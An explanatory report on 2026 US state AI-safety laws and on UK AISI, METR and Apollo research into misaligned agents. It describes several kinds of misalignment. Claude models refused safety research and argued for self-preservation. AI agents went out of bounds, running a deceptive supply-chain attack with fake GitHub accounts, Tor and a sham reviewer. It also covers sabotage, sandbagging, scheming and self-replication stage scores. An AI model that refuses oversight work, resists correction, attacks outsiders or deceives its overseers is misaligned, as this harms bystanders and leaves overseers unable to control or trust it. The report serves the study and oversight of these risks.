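Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to use one. California also does not require Cal OES to read developers' risk summaries.

### What the auditor checks in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, copies most of California's SB 53, including the thresholds that decide which companies it covers. The main difference is that Illinois requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one.

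The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with one section of the act. Under that section, a large developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report with each new model, including summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk
- send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks and about its compliance

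The framework must address loss of control by explaining how the company manages catastrophic risks from models that get around oversight during internal use. It must also explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

The audit's value depends on what the company has promised. If a company commits in its framework to investigating every alert about an agent within 24 hours and having a named executive approve continuing the run, an auditor can check the alert log against that promise and find each lapse. The auditor has little to check if the company promises only to monitor its agents "as appropriate". The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the company's risk limits are sensible.

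It does call for a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This assessment could have helped at OpenAI in early July, when nobody who understood the evidence about the agents had the power to stop the run. But because the audit is annual, it might not find such a weakness until after the accident.

The auditor gets unredacted documents and any other materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict its notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't tie the payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

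The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the act, so the audit doesn't directly cover whether a developer reported what it should have. Illinois copied California's four definitions of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so a break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably be no more reportable in Illinois than in California. Illinois only shortens the reporting deadline, from 15 days to 72 hours.

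### California's auditors without a duty to audit

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two auditor laws on September 9, 2026. The first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

The statute refers to "the risks posed by an AI system or model", which is broad enough to include loss of control but does not mention it. Each organisation proposes its own tests when it applies. A group that specialises in catching models that sabotage their monitors could qualify, but presumably so could one that only checks recruitment software for bias.

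SB 813 expressly allows developers not to hire any of these organisations, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The organisations must report to the legislature every year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found in any developer's model. Developers have one incentive to take part. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

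The second law, AB 1405, regulates how auditors behave more than what they look for. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. They can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, or accept an audit if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the register.

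Auditors' independence is already a practical problem. Someone will have to decide, for example, whether the computing credits METR accepted from OpenAI count as a tie that impairs its independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes METR's Rif Saurous telling a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them.

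None of these three laws requires a developer to undergo an audit in 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and she may be right that more states will pass audit laws.

### How New York narrowed its trigger

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act, had a reporting trigger that would have suited the breakouts of 2026 much better than California's. Apart from actual disasters, it covered four kinds of event:

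- a frontier model autonomously doing something that no user had requested
- theft or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

Under the New York bill, an event of this kind had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but nobody had to be hurt first. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that no user had told them to attack, after OpenAI's isolation measures failed, so the dispute would have been about whether this showed an increased risk of critical harm. California's deception clause raises a similar question, but it counts only the deception of the developer as evidence, while the New York bill would have counted the whole attack.

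Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended text takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois definitions closely track those of California and the amended New York act, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three sets of definitions nearly identical. If New York's incident trigger follows the shared wording, an unrequested break-in that injures nobody no longer qualifies as an incident.

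Law firms disagree about the casualty threshold in New York's new text. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) puts it at 100 people, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts it at more than 50 in all three states. The 2025 bill used 100, so Skadden may have been describing the older version.

According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the common template as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Uniform rules are cheaper to follow and let officials in different states compare what they receive. But other states copied the gap in California's definition along with the rest of the template, and three legislatures would now have to act to close it.

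### An order, an accord and an inquiry in Washington

In December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage state rules of this kind by signing an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois and California both passed their audit laws after he signed it. The Illinois law lets a developer follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule requires equivalent incident reporting and independent audits.

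On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company would break no law by hiring a weak auditor or none. The promised audit otherwise seems similar to the Illinois audit, without the wait until 2028.

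The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is in a stronger position because it can compel companies to produce documents. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes both companies. A company that advertises its agents as contained when they aren't may have deceived its customers. Consumer law applies less clearly to a careless experiment on a model the company doesn't sell, because it is harder to identify a customer who was deceived.

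Congress could give a federal agency direct authority over loss of control. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme. In July 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, helped introduce a bipartisan bill that MLex mentions in connection with AI audits.

Neither bill had become law by late November. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before the members elected that month take their seats in January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

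### Newsom's order and the "kill switch"

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how California might require outside audits and a way to shut models down, both of which he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047. The order didn't require any company to install a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Officials and outside experts had until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Newsom also asked how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", because SB 53's reporting rules don't cover such a range.

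The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the results of a report by a state agency. The agency consulted Cal OES and four experts: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter product leader who sits on the board of a non-profit; Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich, who are professors; and Alondra Nelson, who directs a research programme. No developer wrote the report, though developers may have influenced its ideas.

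UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how the shutdown power would work:

1. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of loss of human control.
2. They could then order the developer to halt the model, using the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
3. The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it.
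4. Officials would lift the order when the immediate danger had passed, and Cal OES would investigate and update its safety guidance.

Loss of human control is a separate ground for using this power, so the state wouldn't have to wait for an injury. The power is meant for cases where a developer can't or won't contain its own system. Few other American proposals would bind an unwilling company during an emergency.

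It depends heavily on another recommendation, because officials can't halt a run they don't know about. In July 2026, no state official had a legal right to be told about OpenAI's agents. The report recommends widening the range of reportable incidents and cutting the normal deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. If the wider definition had covered the takeover that OpenAI discovered on July 5, the company would have had to report it by July 7, a day earlier than under SB 1047.

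The report's audit proposals go well beyond SB 813. Developers would have to accept testing by licensed auditors throughout training, internal use and release, and the auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters adds that the state might assign auditors to companies, which would remove most of the "soft pressure" that Saurous described. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

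The report's most contested recommendation concerns AI systems that build their successors. The state would get standby power to cap this work if it created a material risk of catastrophe, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to it. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes the report as saying "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want a cap now because they expect the danger to become clear only when it is too late.

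They have a point about speed, but an immediate cap would need a number, and the state doesn't yet know how much of this work the companies do. Compulsory disclosure would provide part of the answer, but officials still wouldn't know what amount is dangerous, so they could easily hold a standby power for years without agreeing on when to use it.

All of this needs new legislation. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted bills and wanted them passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators couldn't introduce bills until they returned on December 7. If they miss Newsom's deadline, the plan passes to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges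 January Action* (2026).

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. The injunction would be more drastic than any of these laws.

The application is part of a lawsuit that Uthmeier filed in June, mainly about harm to children and ChatGPT's alleged part in a mass shooting. Most of the restrictions he wants concern those subjects and advertising, but his case for halting development rests largely on loss of control. In the application, he cites the attack on Hugging Face and the agents' access to the Australian health portal. WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) reports that he also quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's non-profit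 foundation, who sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) explains why Uthmeier thinks he can get an injunction before a trial. Someone who asks for an injunction normally has to prove that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Uthmeier argues that the state doesn't have to, because Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices expressly allows injunctions, and that he only has to show that the state is substantially likely to win the case.

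That argument may partly support his advertising claims, where he can compare what OpenAI told Floridians with what it knew. It seems much weaker as a reason to stop a company in California from training a model that no Floridian has used. The judge would also have to decide who counts as independent and what they would need to see before approving a model, without the standards that California has given itself until 2028 to develop.

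The motion was still pending at the end of September, when FOX 13 covered it in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

California subpoenaed OpenAI in September and has since sued it. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in the week that Newsom released his recommendations, seeking to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. The suit looks easier to win than Uthmeier's injunction because it asks a court to judge attacks that have already happened, as courts routinely do, and doesn't require the judge to supervise AI research. However, it would restrain OpenAI less directly.

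### Whether developers changed course

Most of these measures could not have had a direct effect by December 2026. New York's act had not taken effect, the first Illinois audits were more than a year away, and Newsom's recommendations were still proposals. A developer might prepare early, for example by choosing an auditor or testing a shutdown procedure, but that would be hard to distinguish from precautions it wanted to take anyway.

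If any of these actions had an effect, it was most likely OpenAI's decision to pause training of its most capable models. The company announced the pause on Friday, September 25. Uthmeier filed his motion the following Monday, and the White House accord came on Tuesday, so neither can have caused the pause. Newsom's order came a week before the pause, and the FTC's inquiry may also have preceded it. They could have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the order imposed no duty on the company.

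OpenAI credited none of them. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI didn't need anyone else's approval to resume training, and Pusateri said it would do so when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

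## Government institutes' own research on misaligned and autonomous AI

Someone has to test a model to find out whether it would work against the people in charge of it, because its developer's documents won't reveal this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department, has tested frontier models since November 2023. It studies whether they can copy themselves, whether they would sabotage safety research, and what they do when breaking the rules is the easiest way to finish a task. In July 2026, AISI took up to three days to notice that its own test agents were attacking strangers on the internet.

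### The Alignment Project

AISI works on control protocols, but it expects them to stop working reliably once models become too capable for human auditors to check, so it also carries out and funds alignment research. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute set out three problems that alignment methods would have to solve together:

- *Oversight.* Developers train models by rewarding good work. They need a way to do this when people can't efficiently judge the work, as with a very long mathematical proof.
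- *Hidden patterns.* Training leaves some errors. Researchers need to know that these are random and don't form a pattern that would lead the model to subvert its users' intentions later.
- *Full effort.* People will probably need AI assistants to help them supervise other AI systems, which works only if the assistants do the job as well as they can.

This is basic research, which protects people only once a developer builds the results into its training. AISI pays outside researchers to do much of it through a fund called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects, along with new partners who brought the total funding to £27 million. The British government pays only part of that total. If the 60 projects received all of it, they would get £450,000 each on average, more than twice the maximum grant from the institute's earlier Challenge Fund. The projects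 were less than a year old in December 2026, so they are unlikely to have changed how companies train models by then.

### Whether a model can copy itself

A model that has copied itself to servers its developer doesn't control is hard to switch off. AISI's RepliBench benchmark splits self-replication into smaller tasks, such as passing financial services' identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

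This doesn't mean that either model could copy itself six times out of ten. A model would have to complete four stages in a row, and the best scores for each stage in the third quarter of 2025 were uneven:

| Stage | Best score by any model |
|---|---|
| Obtain its own weights | 80% |
| Obtain computing power | 84% |
| Copy itself onto the new machines | 46% |
| Keep its access to them | 70% |

If success at one stage did not affect success at the next, an agent with the best score at every stage would complete all four about 22 per cent of the time. The real figure could be much lower, because the tasks are simplified and a real agent would also have to go unnoticed. But a real agent might be able to try again after failing, which would raise the figure.

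RepliBench measures a model's ability to copy itself rather than its inclination to do so. AISI gives the model the task, and in 2025 it had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. The results are therefore a poor guide to how likely a model is to escape. They are more useful for deciding how securely to contain a model, because containment has to hold even if the model's inclinations are worse than expected.

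The results are also more than a year old. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol took some similar steps on the real internet during another AISI test. It was dealing with real companies instead of simplified stand-ins, though it wasn't trying to copy itself. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model opened accounts with six companies that provide internet addresses or connections and got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

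A test of a model's skill is unreliable if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call "sandbagging". AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming, although a few noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The monitor could only catch models that wrote down their intentions. AISI also instructed models to sandbag, to see whether it could detect them doing so. Its detectors became less accurate when a larger model did a complex task, so the transcript finding is least reassuring for the most demanding tests. The drop in accuracy may be because deliberate failures are hard to tell from genuine mistakes.

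### Whether a model would sabotage safety research

A misaligned model helping with safety research could sabotage it, for example by writing poor training data. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for such sabotage: OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers simulated the setting by giving a scenario to a second model, the evaluator, which wrote the human user's messages and made up the results of the tested model's tool use. The tested model played a research assistant inside Anthropic. In one kind of scenario, its job was to help make a model, sometimes itself, less inclined to preserve itself. The tested model could sabotage this work by doing it badly and reporting that it had gone well. If the tested model refused or became suspicious, the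 evaluator could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

An automated grader flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the model had a reasonable justification for doing the task imperfectly.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 refused much more than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and often declined research that would reduce a model's autonomy. Sometimes they argued that self-preservation could be valid, and at other times they objected to taking part in their own training without human approval. A safety team would probably worry about the first objection and welcome the second. The overall refusal rate was the same whether or not the research threatened to change the tested model itself, which counts against the idea that the models were mainly protecting themselves.

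Refusing openly is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher knows the work hasn't been done, but it can still delay safety research. Sonnet 4.5 refused even to help AISI's staff format text for this study because the research involved deception.

The main doubt about the study is whether the models knew they were being tested. AISI's simulation was convincing on ordinary coding tasks. When asked to tell it apart from records of real work, the most successful model was right only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models were far more reliable at telling the sabotage scenarios apart from real work. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because tasks this sensitive look like tests however realistic the surroundings are.

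In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported on a larger round of tests, with 297 scenarios and four newer Anthropic models. Two of the models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, were pre-release versions. None of the four sabotaged research spontaneously, and the two pre-release models almost never refused to help.

AISI also added a harder test, in which the model took over a task that another AI had begun to sabotage. The model could correct the problem or carry on. The last column below covers only cases where a model carried on and the earlier AI's reasoning about sabotage was visible to it.

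| Model | Carried on with the sabotage | Presented the work as harmless despite its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | Not applicable |

A model could face this situation inside a company where several models share work. Most of the time, even Mythos Preview didn't actively continue the sabotage. When it did, it usually disguised what it was doing, and AISI doesn't know why. It's also unclear whether a model that continues someone else's sabotage is more likely to start its own.

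These two studies are decent evidence that the models tested did not routinely sabotage safety research when they had the chance. They can't rule out that a model would wait until it was confident its sabotage would go undetected. All the models in the April study could recognise the scenarios as tests when asked. Both studies looked for misalignment only in research work, so they would have missed the behaviour that AISI encountered three months later.

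### AISI's agents attack real people

AISI had several warnings that its cyber tests needed tight supervision. In early July 2026 it reported that models had found and exploited critical flaws in AISI's own live systems during a planned exercise. On July 21 it published a study reporting that every model it had tested for cheating, meaning the pursuit of a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, had tried to cheat. When asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

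Four days after the cheating study came out, agents in an AISI test began attacking people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made 122 attempts to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It didn't tell the agents to leave outside people and systems alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds.

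In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models had no known violations in their combined 44 runs.

The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. iTnews and AISI describe how one Mythos 5 agent went about it:

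1. The agent mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet addresses.
2. It created fake accounts on GitHub, using the anonymity network Tor to get round the sign-up checks. It then proposed a change to an open-source project that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained malware.
3. A second fake account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. The agent also sent the developers emails pressing them to approve it.
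4. When another GitHub user called the change malicious, the agent denied it. It publicly claimed to have fixed an honest mistake while replacing the malware with a new version.
5. A human maintainer of the project refused the change.

In another run, an agent published its GitHub login details so that other agents on the same task could use them, and later agents did. The OpenAI agents on the German wiki also cooperated in a public place.

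AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert about the Tor traffic on July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI says it found no resulting harm, but that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. The person who blocked the code was a volunteer or employee on an outside project and had no warning that a government test was under way.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. He is right that AISI took an obvious risk, and AISI admits accepting this risk with earlier models and not reconsidering soon enough as models became more capable. The deception is harder to attribute to the set-up. Nobody asked the agent to invent a reviewer or lie to its critics, and some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

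AISI notified GitHub, then publicly disclosed the incident on August 4, a week after discovering it. It scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour and planned a review by METR, the private evaluator that had examined OpenAI's July attack. Also on August 4, a second outside tester disclosed attacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

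Part of the danger is inherent in testing. To find out the worst a model can do, a tester wants the most capable version, without its filters, in a realistic environment with plenty of time. These conditions also make an accident more likely or more serious. Each new tester is another organisation that has to contain the model, and it may have fewer security staff than the developer.

AISI has since made staff justify giving agents internet access and begun to introduce monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. It ran its next big cyber test, reported on December 1, with the internet off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that both models took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's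 hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had automated defences but no security team.

A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. This put no outsider at risk because internet access was off. But AISI had again made a mistake in its own set-up, and these models were much better than the earlier ones at exploiting such mistakes.

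### Why Mythos 5 carried on

Mythos 5 may have attacked real people because it thought they were part of the test. During the July run, the agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it concluded that the two developers belonged to the exercise. Better information might be enough to stop a model that attacks strangers by mistake, but a model that attacks people regardless of whether they are real would need much more.

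In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported experiments on this question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the situation as a simulation and gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far. In some runs they let it continue, and in others they asked it whether continuing would cause harm. They then edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

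The correction made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often attacked in situations where, if researchers asked, it said an attack would hurt real people. It sometimes gave bad reasons for thinking a target was simulated, but never gave bad reasons for thinking one was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, because the conclusion always let the model continue the task.

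Anthropic's own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the worst run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The set-up alone can't explain a gap that large. Every replay started partway through a run that had already gone badly, so the 83 per cent isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks strangers.

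In the October findings, Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real people. A model's belief that it is in a simulation therefore doesn't show that it would behave well outside one. This also weakens a common objection to simulated tests, that models misbehave in them only because they can tell nothing is at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Someone who reads in a log that the target is fictional may see no reason to step in.

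### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

AISI used what it had learned from past incidents to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The agents worked in a simulated internet, again with the developer's cyber filters off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra's methods included using fake identities and posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

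The headline is a little misleading, because the 29.2 per cent seems to come from runs with the original instructions. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets outside the list, so clear instructions apparently help a good deal but don't solve the problem.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person answering these requests might have stopped many of the attacks, but companies want agents largely for work that nobody has to watch.

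According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra is generally more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its security and safety limits. This can be true even if AISI's figures are right, because a model can follow the rules more often overall and still do worse in one dangerous situation. OpenAI's claim covers its alignment evaluations as a whole, while AISI built its test around a type of failure that had already occurred.

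For the same reason, 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that Astra will attack someone in ordinary use. Ordinary customers use it with filters designed to block this behaviour, and most of their tasks give it no reason to attack anyone. The result is more relevant to developers and testers who run Astra with the filters off, as OpenAI did with other models before the Hugging Face breach. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thought it "possible" that Astra would attempt such an attack outside a simulation. AISI's method is best at finding new cases of known failures and, according to Help Net Security's article, AISI concluded that spotting unfamiliar ones remains an urgent, unsolved problem.

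### The American centre and the international network

The US AI Safety Institute, AISI's counterpart in the Department of Commerce, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its new role was to be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name a few months earlier, but AISI went on to expand its work on loss of control.

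The two institutes have tested models together since 2024. AISI lists joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026, the two institutes assessed the hacking skill of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. This helps in judging how dangerous the model would be if misused and how far China is behind, but it doesn't show whether Kimi K3 would deceive its developer. The American work most relevant to loss of control is probably the testing of automated AI development that President Biden ordered in a 2024 memorandum.

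The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects institutes from several countries. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, members tested methods for evaluating agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The work on leaks is relevant to loss of control because an agent can leak information without any malicious user. The network has since concentrated on agreeing how to test, including at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Such agreement is valuable because small changes to a test can greatly alter its result, as AISI found when it reworded Astra's instructions. But AISI's list of its work up to late October 2026 includes no test by the network of whether models sabotage, deceive or evade the people in charge of them.

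Cooperation between institutes also has little effect on what governments know about developers. In May 2026, AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share research and good testing practice, but the Australian government still depended on OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare breach.

### What developers did with the findings

The change most likely to have come from AISI's misalignment research is a drop in how often Anthropic's models refuse to help with safety research. In November 2025, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reported that Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused. Five months later, Anthropic's two newest models almost never refused. AISI was working with Anthropic throughout, so the company may well have acted on the finding. But Anthropic uses its own models for research and could easily have noticed the problem on its own. AISI calls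 the result an improvement and doesn't claim credit for it.

There is less sign of an effect on releases. AISI tested Astra before its release, but the results came out on September 28, after OpenAI had published the model's system card, a document describing its tests and risks, on September 3. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but it hasn't publicly attributed any delay or restriction to them. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a September 9 amendment warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The warning fits AISI's findings but doesn't show that they prompted the amendment.

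After the July incident, Anthropic investigated a failure that an outside tester had found. It also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express. If so, the attack is better evidence about AISI's monitoring than about how dangerous Mythos 5 is inside Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claim, and the company's own models had breached three organisations during its tests earlier in the year.

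The firmest changes were to AISI's own safeguards on internet access and live monitoring. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Other testers and developers could adopt the same rule, but AISI can't require them to.

AISI also cannot require a developer to provide a model. It gets access through voluntary agreements, and the terms affect what it can find. For the first sabotage study, it could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, while Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, did so in 36.3 per cent of cases. Because GPT-5's full reasoning was hidden, Souly and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was less suspicious or only appeared to be. The larger study in April included no OpenAI models.

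## Independent evaluators and non-profit researchers

METR, Apollo Research and a few other private groups, like AISI, need a developer's permission to test its models. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023, eight months before AISI began testing frontier models. None of these groups can compel a developer to do anything, but one of them proposed the safety framework, which the leading developers then adopted.

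### Where safety frameworks came from

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. The team set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on September 26, 2023. According to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those measures improve.

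Suppose a developer's security is good enough only for models that can't copy themselves to outside servers. Under such a policy, the developer tests whether each new model can do this. If one can, the developer must improve its security before going further.

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, also in September 2023. It defined four AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions for more capable models. The two documents came out too close together for their dates to show who influenced whom, but LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a page of links last edited that October, credits ARC Evals with the proposal and Anthropic with a version of it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By February 2025, METR's list of such policies covered eight companies: Anthropic,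 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

The companies adopted the thresholds more readily than the checks on them. ARC Evals had also asked how outsiders could verify that a developer was keeping its commitments, and how to prevent rushed or opaque policy changes. The companies still do that checking themselves, so they control how the non-profit's design works in practice.

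### Training models not to scheme

Outside groups have also done technical research on making models safer. Redwood Research and others, for example, have developed control protocols. Apollo Research concentrates on *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In 2025 Apollo worked with OpenAI to test whether training could reduce scheming, and Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*.

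Because a model that schemes well would hide it, the researchers counted *covert actions*, which are easier to observe. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one scenario, a model comes across a document stating that the developer won't deploy models that do too well in chemistry. It then takes a chemistry test, and can either answer honestly or get some questions wrong on purpose.

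The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers wrote a short set of rules. A model should not act covertly or deceive people strategically, it should share its reasoning and intentions, and it should raise conflicts between its instructions with a person.
2. OpenAI trained versions of two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall these rules and reason about them before acting.
3. The researchers compared the models before and after training on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to be very different from the training tasks.

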